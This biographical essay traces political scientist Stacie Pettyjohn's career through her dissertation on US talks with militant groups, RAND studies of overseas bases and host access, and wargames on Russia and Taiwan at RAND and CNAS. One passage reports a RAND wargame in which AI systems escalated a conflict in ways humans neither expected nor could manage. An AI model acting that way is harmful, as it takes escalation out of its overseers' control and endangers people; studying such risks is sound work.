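# Stacie Pettyjohn's career, from RAND political scientist to director of the CNAS Defense Program

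## Education, doctoral research and early fellowships

Stacie Pettyjohn is an American political scientist who studies how the United States bases, equips and tests its armed forces. She works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, where she is a senior fellow and runs the Defense Program. Before that, she spent more than ten years at the RAND Corporation.

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that began as a US Army Air Forces project at the end of the Second World War and became independent in 1948. US government agencies pay for most of its work. Project AIR FORCE, the RAND division in which Pettyjohn later held a senior post, does research for the US Air Force with Air Force funding. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, two former Pentagon officials, founded CNAS in 2007. CNAS has a wider mix of funders than RAND, with money from foundations,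 companies, governments and individuals. Its donors include defense contractors, a potential conflict of interest when CNAS staff write about what the Pentagon should buy.

Much of Pettyjohn's later work concerns defense posture, meaning where a country keeps its forces and bases, and the agreements that let it use them. The agreements matter as much as the bases because a host government can refuse to let foreign forces fly a particular mission from its soil. Another large part of her work is wargames, in which people play the sides in a conflict, make decisions and face the consequences under set rules. Researchers use them to see what choices people make under pressure and where a plan fails.

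Pettyjohn has a BA in history and political science from the Ohio State University, and an MA and a PhD in foreign affairs from the University of Virginia, according to CNAS (2021). CNAS doesn't give the years of the degrees. She was still a doctoral candidate in January 2008, when the American Political Science Association published *In Profile* (2008), a short notice about her work. Her dissertation, then titled "Talking with Terrorists: American Policy toward the ANC, PLO, Sinn Fein, and Hamas", was a study of diplomacy.

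### The dissertation

The four groups in the title are the African National Congress, which fought white minority rule in South Africa; the Palestine Liberation Organization; Sinn Fein, the Irish republican party tied to the Irish Republican Army (IRA); and Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement. The subject became topical when Hamas won the Palestinian legislative election of January 2006. In *The decision to begin talks with terrorists*, Byman (2006) noted that this created a problem for the United States, which had long worked with the Palestinian Authority, because members of a terrorist group now held senior positions in it.

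Pettyjohn asked when the United States will begin a public dialogue with a terrorist organisation. She also asked under which conditions this engagement helps to turn the organisation into a legitimate political party, and when it encourages more violence.

The word "public" narrows the first question considerably. Governments often talk to armed groups in secret, and US intelligence officers had contacts with the PLO in the 1970s while official policy ruled out negotiation. An administration can deny secret contacts, but open ones give the group some recognition, anger the ally it is fighting and expose the president to criticism at home, so the decision to go public needs its own explanation.

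She also limited her study to terrorist organisations that pursue nationalist goals, attack states allied or aligned with the United States, and have both a political and a military wing, as the *JR Peace Scholar Dissertation Program* set out in 2007. The program belongs to the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984. The nationalist criterion excludes movements such as al-Qaeda, whose aims no single territorial settlement could meet. Because the groups attack an ally, the United States is a third party with some freedom to choose its policy. A group with a political wing has people whom diplomats can meet and an organisation that could outlast the fighting.

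The public history of the four cases runs roughly as follows.

| Group | State it fought | First open US dialogue | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANC | South Africa | January 1987, when Secretary of State George Shultz met Oliver Tambo, the ANC's president | Governing party from 1994 |
| PLO | Israel | December 1988 | US suspension of the dialogue in June 1990; Oslo accord with Israel in 1993 |
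| Sinn Fein | United Kingdom | Early 1994, with a US visa for its leader, Gerry Adams | IRA disarmament, complete in September 2005 |
| Hamas | Israel | None when Pettyjohn was writing | Election victory in 2006, with its armed wing intact |

The four groups are useful to compare because US policy toward them varied. Washington eventually talked openly to three of them and was refusing to talk to the fourth. The PLO and Hamas fought the same US ally over the same land, so the ally's identity cannot by itself explain why American officials treated them differently. USIP described the project as a "comparative longitudinal study", which means that Pettyjohn also followed each group over time. She could therefore compare the ANC of 1980, which Washington shunned, with the ANC of 1987, while many features of the group and the conflict stayed constant.

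The United States has seldom engaged groups of this kind, so a set of cases in which it did so three times out of four is not typical. The cases can suggest what tends to be present when engagement happens, but not how often it happens or how it would go with a group that has no political wing. Pettyjohn drew on US government documents, memoirs, interviews and secondary sources. These suit a question about what officials were thinking, though memoirs and interviews can be shaped by hindsight.

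### When the United States talks, and what talking achieves

Pettyjohn gave an answer to the first question in a chapter of USIP's *Engaging Extremists*, edited by William Zartman of Johns Hopkins University and Guy Olivier Faure of the Sorbonne. She started from the stated American principle, "make no concessions to terrorists and strike no deals", and asked when an administration will break it.

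In their questions and answers on USIP's *Engaging Extremists*, the editors summarised her argument that the United States will engage a nationalist terrorist organisation only when there are no moderate interlocutors it would prefer to deal with and it believes the organisation is moderating. A catalyst also seems to be needed, an event that changes the expected utility of engagement (the value of each possible result weighted by its likelihood). Talking to terrorists does immediate political damage, while any benefit is later and uncertain, so an administration that sees both conditions met may still prefer to wait until a catalyst makes waiting look worse or success look more likely.

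The PLO's history shows how Pettyjohn's conditions could work together, although her own account may emphasise other factors. In 1975 the United States promised Israel that it would not recognise or negotiate with the PLO until the PLO accepted Israel's right to exist and the main UN resolutions on the conflict. Congress later wrote these terms into law and added that the PLO must renounce terrorism. Washington also had another partner in mind, King Hussein of Jordan, who was a friend of the United States. President Reagan's 1982 peace plan proposed Palestinian self-government in association with Jordan. As long as Hussein was willing to speak for the West Bank, Pettyjohn's first condition was not met.

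The Palestinian uprising that began in December 1987 made the existing policy harder to sustain and seems the most likely catalyst. In July 1988 Hussein gave up Jordan's claim to the West Bank, which removed the preferred moderate and left only the second condition to be met. In November the PLO's parliament in exile accepted the UN resolutions, but American officials found the terms too vague, and Shultz refused the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, a visa to address the United Nations in New York. On 14 December, in Geneva, Arafat renounced terrorism and accepted Israel's right to exist in words close to those Washington had asked for. Shultz opened the dialogue the same day.

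The sequence fits the theory well, but it also shows why the theory is hard to test. The second condition concerns what an administration believes, and the clearest sign that officials believed the PLO was moderating is that they agreed to talk to it. Using that decision as evidence of the belief would make the argument circular. Pettyjohn would need evidence of the belief in documents or testimony from before the decision, which may be one reason she relied on government papers and interviews. The problem is smaller in this case than it would be elsewhere because Washington had published its tests years in advance.

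Sinn Fein is harder to fit to the first condition. Northern Ireland's nationalists already had a moderate party, the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), with more voters than Sinn Fein and strong support in Washington. The short version of the theory predicts that the United States would keep dealing with the SDLP alone, but President Clinton let Adams into the country in 1994 over British objections. The condition could be saved by requiring that a preferred moderate be able to end the violence, which only the republicans could do. John Hume, the SDLP's leader, thought much the same and supported the visa. But this requirement changes the condition from "no moderates exist" to "the moderates cannot settle the conflict alone", which is much easier to meet.

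The Irish case is the more instructive of the two on Pettyjohn's second question, what engagement does to the group. The IRA declared a ceasefire seven months after the visa, ended it with a bomb in London in February 1996, and restored it in July 1997. According to a member of the international commission that oversaw its disarmament, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2007), the IRA put a first quantity of weapons beyond use in late 2001 and more in 2002 and 2003. The commissioners witnessed the disposal of the last of its substantial arsenal in September 2005, more than eleven years after the visa. A researcher who had stopped in 1996 would have counted engagement as a failure, which is a good argument for following each group over a long period. This does not prove that American engagement caused the result, since the British and Irish governments were negotiating throughout.

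The distinction between political and military wings, on which Pettyjohn's choice of cases depends, is also less clear in negotiations than on paper. In Carnegie Council's *Negotiating with Evil* (2010), Mitchell Reiss, a former US envoy to Northern Ireland, recalled a meeting with Sinn Fein officials in suits. One of them thought Reiss had threatened his leader and leaped across the table to hit Reiss, but the leader pulled him back by his belt. Reiss wondered afterwards how different the polished official was from the man of violence.

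Zartman and Faure set out the case against talking, which is that engagement gives a group legitimacy, may encourage others to take up violence in the hope of the same treatment, and offends allies in the conflict area. They accepted that the United States has to begin from a policy of no negotiation, or other groups would line up for talks. But they argued that the terms of an agreement, rather than the act of negotiating, encourage or discourage terrorism. Pettyjohn, in her second question, allowed from the start that engagement itself might make violence worse, and asked when it would.

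### Journal articles

According to CNAS, Pettyjohn has published in the academic journals *Security Studies* and *International Negotiation*. CNAS does not give the title of the *International Negotiation* article. She wrote the *Security Studies* article, "Democratization, Instability, and War: Israel's 2006 Conflicts with Hamas and Hezbollah", with Evan Montgomery, and it was published in 2010. Like her dissertation, it deals with Hamas, but it examines a different problem, the causes of war.

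Political scientists have argued over whether new democracies are dangerous. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder had claimed that states with weak institutions are more likely to go to war partway through a transition to democracy, because politicians competing for new voters turn to nationalism. The events of 2006 are an obvious place to look for this effect. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, had joined Lebanon's cabinet for the first time in 2005, after elections that followed Syria's military withdrawal. Hamas formed a Palestinian government in March 2006. By mid-July Israel was fighting both groups, after they had taken part in separate cross-border raids that captured Israeli soldiers.

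The episode also bears on the dissertation's second question. Both movements had entered electoral politics but kept their weapons, so taking part in elections had not made either an ordinary party. But because Washington was refusing to deal with Hamas at the time, the group's case provides little evidence of what American engagement would have done.

### Three fellowships

Early in her career, Pettyjohn was a research fellow at the Brookings Institution, a peace scholar at USIP, and a TAPIR fellow at RAND. CNAS lists the fellowships in that order. Only the USIP fellowship has firm dates, and the order of the other two must be inferred from the type of fellowship.

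CNAS gives neither the dates nor the terms of Pettyjohn's time at Brookings, a large policy research institute in Washington. Brookings did take in doctoral students in those years. Talmadge (2018), the curriculum vitae of another political scientist, lists a pre-doctoral fellowship in foreign policy studies there in 2008–09. Such fellowships let students work among policy researchers while finishing their dissertations. If Pettyjohn held one, it came before her doctorate, perhaps within a year or two of the USIP award.

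The USIP fellowship funded a year of dissertation research and writing for doctoral students working on the causes and management of international conflict. USIP's *Former Peace Scholars* lists Pettyjohn in the 2007–08 group, whose standard term ran from 1 September 2007 to 31 August 2008. Several of the other scholars used the money for fieldwork in places such as Rwanda and India, while Pettyjohn used hers to write in Washington, close to the officials and documents she needed. On 29 February 2008 she presented the dissertation at a workshop that USIP held with the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, where Zartman ran the conflict management programme.

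The Transatlantic Post-Doc Fellowship for International Relations and Security (TAPIR) prepares people who have recently finished a doctorate for careers in policy research. According to USIP's *Transatlantic Post-Doc Fellowship for International Relations and Security (TAPIR) Program*, fellows spend eight months at each of three institutions, with at least one stay on each side of the Atlantic. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin administers the scheme. Each fellow works with a supervising researcher, joins the host's projects and publishes through the host or in academic journals, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database. In a call for applicants, the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) named the German Academic Exchange Service, Deutsche Bank and the Robert Bosch foundation among the funders, with the European Union paying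 a share.

CNAS says Pettyjohn held this fellowship at RAND, but gives no dates and does not mention the other two stays. The fellowship probably began between 2008 and early 2011, because she did not yet have a doctorate in January 2008 and had been at RAND for more than ten years by the end of March 2021. It took her from a university dissertation on diplomacy to an organisation whose largest customers were the US armed services.

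## RAND, to 2021: overseas bases, the Middle East and wargames

At RAND, Pettyjohn wrote mainly about overseas bases, often for the US Air Force, and later also about wargames. In 2012 RAND published her history of American basing, *U.S. Global Defense Posture, 1783–2011*, a study that RAND's Project AIR FORCE had started on its own initiative.

### A history of American bases

Most earlier studies of the subject covered only the years after 1945. Pettyjohn started at independence and examined how much of the military was abroad in each period and how many facilities it could use there. She also looked at whether the troops expected to fight at their bases or move and fight elsewhere, which she called their operational orientation. A garrison expects to fight in place and needs strong, well-defended bases. Pettyjohn used the term power projection for troops who expect to move and who use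 their bases as launching pads and supply hubs.

Orientation depends on purpose rather than equipment. Although ships can go anywhere, she counted the Cold War navy as part of the garrison because its main job was to support the fighting planners expected in Europe and Asia.

The two questions gave her seven postures, with a transition from 1898 to 1905.

| Period | Posture | Where the forces were and what they were for |
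| --- | --- | --- |
| 1783–1815 | Continental defense | Forts on the Atlantic coast and the western frontier |
| 1815–1898 | Continental defense and commercialism | The same at home, plus small naval squadrons abroad to protect trade |
| 1906–1938 | Oceanic posture and surge deployments | Forces at home and in new overseas territories, sent further out when needed |
| 1938–1941 | Hemispheric defense | Bases around the Americas against a possible German attack |
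| 1943–1949 | Perimeter defense in depth | A planned worldwide network of air and naval bases, never complete |
| 1950–1989 | Consolidated defense in depth | Large garrisons in Western Europe and Northeast Asia |
| 1990–2011 | Expeditionary defense in depth | Fewer troops abroad, ready to go wherever a crisis came |

The posture that changed in 1950 dated from the Second World War, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, planned a network of bases around the edges of the continents. They didn't know who the next enemy would be, so they wanted to be able to strike in many directions. In Pettyjohn's terms, this posture had a wide extent and an orientation toward power projection. Much of the plan was never carried out, because the United States was demobilising and few allies wanted American troops in peacetime. Iceland refused a request for bases in 1945 and joined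 NATO on condition that no foreign forces would be stationed there in peacetime. Even after NATO was created in 1949, the United States meant to supply bombers and ships and leave most of the ground fighting to the Europeans.

After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, American and allied leaders feared that the Soviet Union might also use force, and they thought they knew where the threat was. The number of US troops in Germany rose from 97,820 in 1950 to 244,407 in 1957, in Britain from 5,208 to 63,008, and in Iceland from 3 to 5,246. The orientation of the American presence overseas shifted from power projection to garrison, with most troops living on large bases near where they expected to fight.

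The old plans still helped, because American bombers needed airfields within reach of the Soviet Union and the Joint Chiefs had already picked sites in Iceland, Greenland and the Azores. Pettyjohn concluded that large changes of posture have succeeded only after an outside shock, but that a government with plans ready can move faster when one comes. Vick, Pettyjohn and colleagues later urged Air Force planners, in *Continuity and Contingency in USAF Posture Planning* (2016), to distinguish long-term trends from "headline-grabbing events".

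Pettyjohn acknowledged that the framework is coarse. Most American forces overseas were in Southeast Asia between 1965 and 1972, with nearly 550,000 troops in South Vietnam in 1968, yet she placed those years in a posture defined by garrisons in Europe and Northeast Asia. Answering the two questions also describes a posture without explaining it. For explanations, she looked at the threats of the time, new military technology, and which countries were willing to provide bases.

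In 2012 she saw three pressures on the existing base network. Defense budgets were falling, and some people wanted to save money by closing bases in Europe. Precision-guided weapons had made bases easier to hit from a distance, a danger she returned to in her later work on drones. And people in some host countries objected to the American presence, notably on the Japanese island of Okinawa.

Pettyjohn recommended smaller, plainer sites around the edges of the continents, which cost less to run and are easier for a host government to accept. The savings are not certain, however. RAND's *U.S. Overseas Military Posture* (2013) found that the cost per person is higher abroad than at home, even after counting host contributions. It also found that rotating troops through a base can cost more or less than stationing them there, depending on how often they rotate, for how long, and which units go.

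*The Posture Triangle*, which Pettyjohn wrote with her RAND colleague Alan Vick, a specialist in attacks on air bases, came out in December 2013. By then the Air Force had fewer than 30 major overseas bases, down from nearly 90 six decades earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The main idea of the study is that planners should start from what a base is for. Pettyjohn and Vick (2013), in *The posture triangle*, gave three purposes:

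- Strategic anchors tie the United States to close partners and important regions.
- Forward operating locations let aircraft fight within reach of a war.
- Support links, such as refuelling stops and communications sites, keep forces moving and in contact around the world.

They then tested hundreds of airfields against almost 30 scenarios and identified 13 anchor countries, 11 clusters of bases and 35 en route airfields as particularly valuable. The distinction matters when money is short, because bases that reassure allies every day may be in the wrong places for a war, when airstrips of little use in peacetime may be vital.

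### Why host countries say no

American forces need a host government's permission even for small sites they use only occasionally. In *Access Granted* (2016), Pettyjohn and Jennifer Kavanagh, a fellow RAND political scientist, examined how often governments had refused permission since 1945. They distinguished peacetime access, the standing right to use a base, from contingency access, permission for one particular operation. A country that reliably grants peacetime access may still refuse contingency access.

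Host governments fully approved 90 percent of the formal requests for contingency access in their data. This rate was much higher than the public debate suggested. Turkey's refusal to let American ground troops invade Iraq from its soil in 2003 had strongly influenced that debate.

The 90 percent figure leaves out requests that American officials never made, as Pettyjohn and Kavanagh pointed out. During the Vietnam War, the Air Force wanted to fly B-52 bombers from somewhere closer than Guam. Officials decided against asking for bases in the Philippines, where they expected President Marcos to demand a high price, or on Okinawa, where they feared upsetting relations with Japan. In 1967 they asked Thailand, which agreed, and the missions became about ten hours shorter. The data therefore contain no refusal by Japan or the Philippines in this episode, and the 90 percent figure partly reflects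 how well American officials predict which countries will agree.

Opposition at home and fear of reprisals influenced nearly every refusal or restriction in the case studies. In 1973 Western Europe imported about 80 percent of its oil from the Middle East, and every European ally except Portugal refused to let the United States resupply Israel from bases on its territory. In 1986 France, fearing terrorism, would not let American aircraft cross its airspace to bomb Libya. Libya later fired two missiles at a US Coast Guard station on the Italian island of Lampedusa, although Washington had not asked Italy to support the raid. Fear of reprisals may also be why hosts refused access more often for limited strikes than for major combat operations.

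A government may support a foreign military operation even when its public opposes it. In one poll during NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, 96 percent of Greeks opposed the bombing, but their government still provided ports, fuel lines and an air base because it wanted to be a good ally. Governments were also more willing to help when they could present an operation as legitimate. In 2011 the Arab League's call for a no-fly zone over Libya made it easier for European countries to lend their bases.

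Permission can change from day to day. When the United States sent troops to Lebanon in 1958, Greece, Austria and Israel changed their terms a total of ten times in less than four months. A permanent U.S. base in a country did not make that country more likely to approve an operation.

Decisions to end peacetime access usually have causes that develop more slowly. Morocco's king demanded an American withdrawal after public anger over bases that the United States had obtained from France, the former colonial power. In 1966 President de Gaulle gave American forces a year to leave France. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found the greatest risk with transactional partners, their term for governments that provide bases mainly in return for money or arms. Pettyjohn gave Kyrgyzstan as the leading example in an interview with Pulwer (2017), in *Issues of Access*. The United States paid more and more for Manas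 Air Base, at one point in a bidding war with Russia, and lost it in 2014. The safest hosts were enduring partners such as Britain, Germany and Australia, where leaders strongly support the relationship even without a shared threat. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh advised the Pentagon to keep its bases in such countries and avoid transactional partners where possible.

Kavanagh told Pulwer that the link between the type of relationship and access held up across all their statistical models. The finding still risks being circular, as does the theory in Pettyjohn's dissertation, because leaders who support the American presence are likely to approve requests anyway. The advice is also hard to follow in places like Central Asia, where a transactional partner may be the only one available.

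In the same interview, Pettyjohn speculated that if the Trump administration treated alliances as deals, allies would start to do the same and so become less reliable.

Kavanagh later became more sceptical of the whole network. *Aligning global military posture with US interests* (2025), which she co-wrote at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, warned that temporary deployments slowly become permanent and that protected allies spend too little on their own forces. Pettyjohn had noted in 2012 that an overseas presence tends to last for decades, but she saw this as a reason to plan it well. She recommended that the Pentagon expand in important regions whenever a rising threat made host countries more willing.

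### Research on the Middle East

Pettyjohn also contributed to two long RAND studies of Islamist militancy. FPRI's *Stacie L. Pettyjohn*, a biography from her RAND years, lists *Deradicalizing Islamist Extremists* (2010), which she wrote with Angel Rabasa, Jeremy Ghez and Christopher Boucek. Like her dissertation, the report dealt with how militants give up violence, but it covered prisoners and recruits as well as whole organisations.

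They asked whether governments should aim for disengagement, in which a militant stops fighting, or deradicalisation, in which the militant also gives up the beliefs behind it. They studied government programmes in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Europe, and found that the best-designed ones drew on local culture, so one country could not simply copy another's. This finding concerns design more than results, which are hard to judge because governments usually supply the figures on how many graduates return to violence and often choose easier prisoners for the programmes.

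*The Air War Against the Islamic State* appeared in 2021, with Becca Wasser as lead author and Pettyjohn among her co-authors. They examined how much airpower contributed to the group's defeat in Iraq and Syria during Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign that began in 2014. They concluded that airpower was essential but would probably not have won alone. Iraqi and Syrian ground forces had to retake the territory, and because the strategy put them in the lead, the air campaign often had to fit their pace and plans. The conclusion can't be tested directly, so it depends on reconstructing what the aircraft did and what happened on the ground afterwards.

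### The gray zone games

From 2014 to 2020 Pettyjohn codirected the RAND Center for Gaming. One of her best-documented projects there, again with Wasser, dealt with Russian gray zone tactics, or coercion short of open war. RAND's *Competing in the Gray Zone* drew on a series of wargames about these tactics in Europe.

*Competing in the Gray Zone* (Pettyjohn and Wasser, 2020), a set of slides about the project, defined gray zone tactics as ambiguous political, economic, informational or military actions aimed mainly at public opinion. A government uses them to advance its interests while trying to avoid retaliation, escalation or intervention by others. Many officials had treated the gray zone as a phase between peace and war. Pettyjohn and Wasser objected that Russia uses these tactics in every phase, so the label did little to help officials choose a response to a particular act.

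One of the games was a card game about the Balkans. *Gaming Gray Zone Tactics*, by Wasser, Oberholtzer and colleagues, describes a Russian player who tries to gain influence and undermine NATO's unity, while separate European and American teams try to protect their allies without provoking a war. Splitting the West into two teams was sensible because a single Western player would have had no unity for Russia to undermine. The game was structured, meaning that the designers set out the possible moves and their effects beforehand. This makes sessions easier to compare but leaves players less room to come up with their own moves.

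Pettyjohn and Wasser concluded from the games that NATO and the European Union probably could not force Russia to stop its nonviolent tactics but might deter more serious aggression, according to the Information Professionals Association's *How to Counter Russia's Gray Zone Tactics*, which reproduced the key findings. They advised governments to distinguish everyday meddling from more aggressive and focused campaigns. They judged the Balkans and Russia's neighbours in the former Soviet Union particularly vulnerable, and thought the West was winning the competition overall without recognising it.

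Other research can check how vulnerable different countries are. The finding on deterrence rests more heavily on the games, where people playing Russia decided what would deter them. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 doesn't refute that finding, because Ukraine was outside NATO, but it is a reminder that the person who made the real decision had not taken part in the games.

### What a game can show

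After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, RAND used its own money to run a wargame in which Russia attacked the Baltic states. At an event recorded in the Hoover Institution's *Women of Wargaming* (2025), Pettyjohn recalled that the researchers learned that a handful of local defense units could not hold the territory and that air power could not stop a large invasion quickly enough. Wargames usually assume that an event has happened rather than estimate how likely it is, so the game could not show whether Russia would attack. It did expose a plan that would fail if Russia attacked, and a few plausible failures are enough to justify reviewing a plan. Pettyjohn credited the game with leading NATO to put battle groups in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, though the seizure of Crimea had already alarmed the alliance.

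Games can be unreliable evidence because analysts can run them only a limited number of times, and the results may depend on who plays and what the designers assumed. Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear scientist at Berkeley who spoke at the same event, had worked on a game with more than 400 players, some of whom had low-yield nuclear weapons as well as the usual larger ones. The extra weapons made no significant difference to how likely players were to use nuclear weapons, but when her team asked the same question in a survey, they made nuclear use more likely. Goldblum suggested that people feel more responsible for their actions in a game than in a survey. She may be right, but there is no safe way to find out which method comes closer to real behaviour.

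A sponsor can also use a game to win an argument. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, described one such case at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. While the Pentagon was debating low-yield nuclear weapons, the command publicised a game with Defense Secretary Mark Esper as a player and announced that the game had shown the need for such weapons.

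Pettyjohn accepts much of this criticism. She told the Hoover audience that validating concepts was her least favourite use of games, and that games do not give precise answers. Analysts who want precise answers need models they can run thousands of times. She also thinks that a game teaches little unless its players can make informed decisions, either because they are experts or because the designers have limited their choices to sensible ones. She acknowledged that limiting the choices builds in more of the designers' own bias.

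The gamers' main defence is that games raise questions nobody had thought to ask. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who had recently become codirector of the Center for Gaming, cited the economist Thomas Schelling, who ran games at RAND. Schelling held that even very intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. An opponent who is trying to win may find some of those things. This is a good argument for using games to generate ideas, but the ideas still need testing by other means.

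Wong's own example was a game about artificial intelligence and deterrence in which the machines escalated the conflict in ways that humans did not expect and could not manage. According to her biographies, Pettyjohn worked on games about related subjects, human-machine collaboration and combat teaming, in which people and machines work or fight together. The biographies are the only source for those games, so it is not clear what she learned from them.

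### Last post at RAND

From 2019 to 2021 Pettyjohn directed Project AIR FORCE's Strategy and Doctrine Program, which had administered her 2012 history of bases. For about a year she also held the gaming post. She taught at the Pardee RAND Graduate School and was an adjunct professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. A 2025 biography mentions, without giving dates, that she worked on nuclear command and control in the Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs. Nuclear command and control is the system through which a president would order the use of nuclear weapons.

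## The move to CNAS in 2021: Taiwan wargames, munitions and nuclear escalation

In 2020, while still at RAND, Pettyjohn volunteered on the defense transition team that helped the Biden administration prepare to take over the Defense Department, according to CNAS. On 30 March 2021 CNAS announced her appointment as senior fellow and director of the Defense Program. Richard Fontaine, its chief executive, said CNAS had chosen her for her expertise in defense strategy, wargaming and force planning (deciding how many troops, ships and aircraft a country needs, and of what kinds). The director leads the program's research on these subjects, and the program includes a wargaming group, the Gaming Lab. Pettyjohn has also kept writing reports, usually with colleagues.

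### Testimony on the defense budget

On 20 July 2021 Pettyjohn testified to the House Armed Services Committee on President Biden's first defense budget, which requested $715 billion for the Pentagon. She objected that the Pentagon wanted new weapons, high readiness and a large force all at once, and might end up "doing few things well". Without big changes, she said, the United States could lose a war against China or Russia. The committee's transcript is titled *Nongovernmental Views on the Fiscal Year 2022 Department of Defense Budget* (2023).

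She was drawing on a new CNAS report, *Risky Business*, which she had written with Jennie Matuschak and Becca Wasser, her co-author from RAND. They designed three strategies, worked out the forces each would need, and tested them in tabletop exercises, in which players talk through their moves. A strategy built around a large, visible force to contest everyday provocations failed against both small land grabs and full invasions. Full-spectrum competition, which tried to balance everyday competition with preparation for a major war, was closest to Biden's policy and could not stop an invasion of Taiwan or the Baltic states. The third strategy, high-end deterrence, put preparing for a future war with a great power first. With it, the United States could win one such war within the existing budget, as long as it accepted more risk in other regions.

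The committee's chairman, Adam Smith, doubted the premise. If the country has to be ready to win an all-out war with China or Russia, he said, "you might as well push the button to infinity" on spending. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that he wanted a military strong enough to inflict more losses than an attacker would accept. Pettyjohn wanted one that could stop an attacker from achieving its aims, an approach called deterrence by denial. To address the cost, she proposed cuts elsewhere, including to part of the active-duty Army, which would work only if presidents stayed out of other large wars.

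Mandy Smithberger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected for a different reason at the same hearing. She said that the Pentagon had wasted $46 billion over a decade on immature technology, and that retiring working equipment to pay for more of it was therefore risky.

### The 2022 Taiwan game

The Gaming Lab runs unclassified games, so CNAS can publish the results and invite outsiders to watch. Without secret information, however, the designers have to estimate how well many weapons would work. According to CNAS, some games are about military operations, some are about political and economic strategy, such as Chinese pressure on Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and others are exercises to draw out expert opinion. Wasser was the lab's co-lead in May 2022 and its lead by April 2023, and later became an adjunct fellow.

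In May 2022 the lab ran a game about Taiwan with NBC's *Meet the Press*, which broadcast it. In the scenario, set in 2027, a new government in Taipei seeks permanent independence and China invades. Michèle Flournoy led the Blue team, which played American defense officials and included Representatives Mike Gallagher and Mikie Sherrill. Joel Wuthnow of the National Defense University led the Red team, which played China's Central Military Commission and included Fontaine and Wasser. Pettyjohn led the White cell, which ran the game and decided the results of each move.

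The game lasted three rounds, representing perhaps several weeks of combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win* gives the main moves:

- Red seized Taiwan's outer islands and struck American bases in Japan, Guam and the Mariana Islands. An air battle over Taiwan was inconclusive.
- Blue spread its aircraft across the region and attacked ports and ships, but left targets far inside China alone.
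- Red hit Australian air bases and fuel depots, and later bases in Hawaii and Alaska.
- Red landed troops and slowly took much of northern Taiwan, including Taipei, at a high cost in ships and aircraft.
- As its frustration grew, Red set off a nuclear weapon over the eastern Pacific, calling it a test, to signal that it could reach the United States. Blue kept fighting.

Play stopped as a ground war was about to begin, with neither side clearly ahead. Both had used most of their best missiles in the first rounds. Pettyjohn said she was surprised by how quickly the fighting escalated and by Blue's belief that Red was bluffing about nuclear weapons.

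In the CNAS report *Dangerous Straits* (2022), Pettyjohn, Wasser and Chris Dougherty concluded that neither side could expect a quick victory. They thought China might threaten to use nuclear weapons or stage a limited nuclear demonstration, despite its promise never to use them first. The reasoning is clearest in the *Foreign Affairs* article *A Fight Over Taiwan Could Go Nuclear* (2022), which argues that a failed invasion could damage the Communist Party's legitimacy, so its leaders might take great risks to avoid one. The report's recommendations were mostly about conventional forces. It urged the Pentagon to buy more long-range missiles, improve its undersea forces, obtain more bases in the region and plan for a long war.

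Red's early attacks on American bases drew the most criticism. Flournoy called them a strategic blunder because they practically guaranteed that Japan and Australia would join the war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who had once planned for Taiwan's defense, called them unrealistic. Players in a later game described in War on the Rocks also decided that attacking American forces made little sense for Beijing when it might avoid fighting the United States.

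Wuthnow replied that Red had expected Japan to join anyway, so it struck while the bases were still relatively easy to hit. General Clinton Hinote, the Air Force's head of strategy, compared the decision to Japan's in 1941, which was also meant to buy time. He added that the game "rhymes" with the more detailed games the Air Force runs for itself. These replies show that a first strike is plausible enough to justify protecting the bases, but not that it is the most likely opening. If China left American forces alone, a president would have to decide whether to enter the war, and we can learn little about that choice from the game.

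### The exercise for Congress

On 19 April 2023 Pettyjohn's program ran a tabletop exercise for the House select committee on U.S. competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Gallagher, who had played in the 2022 game, now chaired the committee. *Bad Blood* (Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick, 2023) described the exercise to the committee a week later. The members of Congress all played on the Blue team, as National Security Council officials advising the president, and two CNAS experts played China. The scenario was again an invasion in 2027, this time after Taipei had refused talks on unification.

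Blue chose from prepared military and economic strategies. It spread its forces out near Taiwan, attacked the invasion fleet with submarines and long-range bombers, and imposed sanctions on several Chinese state banks. Red struck Taiwan and American bases, landed troops, sold US Treasury bonds and banned exports of consumer electronics to the United States. The teams had time for two moves, which covered six days of war. Computer models calculated the losses. Blue lost more than 90 aircraft and two submarines, while Red lost more than 150 aircraft and 100 surface ships. Red put about 50,000 troops ashore, but more than 40,000 died or were otherwise lost in the landings and the ground fighting.

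Blue ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles in three days, while its long-range missiles for land targets would have lasted ten to fourteen days. The designers had assumed that the Pentagon would have bought more munitions and strengthened its bases by 2027, so the real shortage could be worse. Pettyjohn and her colleagues warned that they had run the exercise only once and that the results were preliminary. They gave the most weight to findings that other studies supported, including the missile shortage.

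According to Taipei Times (2023), Gallagher spoke of "a sense of urgency" and a sense that Congress could improve the prospects for peace through legislation. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, told members that the only way to avoid what they would face that night was to deter a war. Both men were already worried about Taiwan, so their remarks are weak evidence that the exercise changed anyone's mind. The exercise did give them a specific list of things to put in that year's defense bill, from multi-year missile contracts to aircraft shelters.

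### Munitions for a long war

If neither side can win in the first weeks, the result depends heavily on which can replace its weapons. In *Production Is Deterrence*, published by CNAS on 28 June 2023, Pettyjohn and Hannah Dennis, a research associate, argued that the Pentagon prioritizes ships, aircraft and vehicles in its budgets and buys missiles in irregular quantities, so manufacturers have little reason to pay for extra machinery and workers and can't quickly produce more missiles when a war starts.

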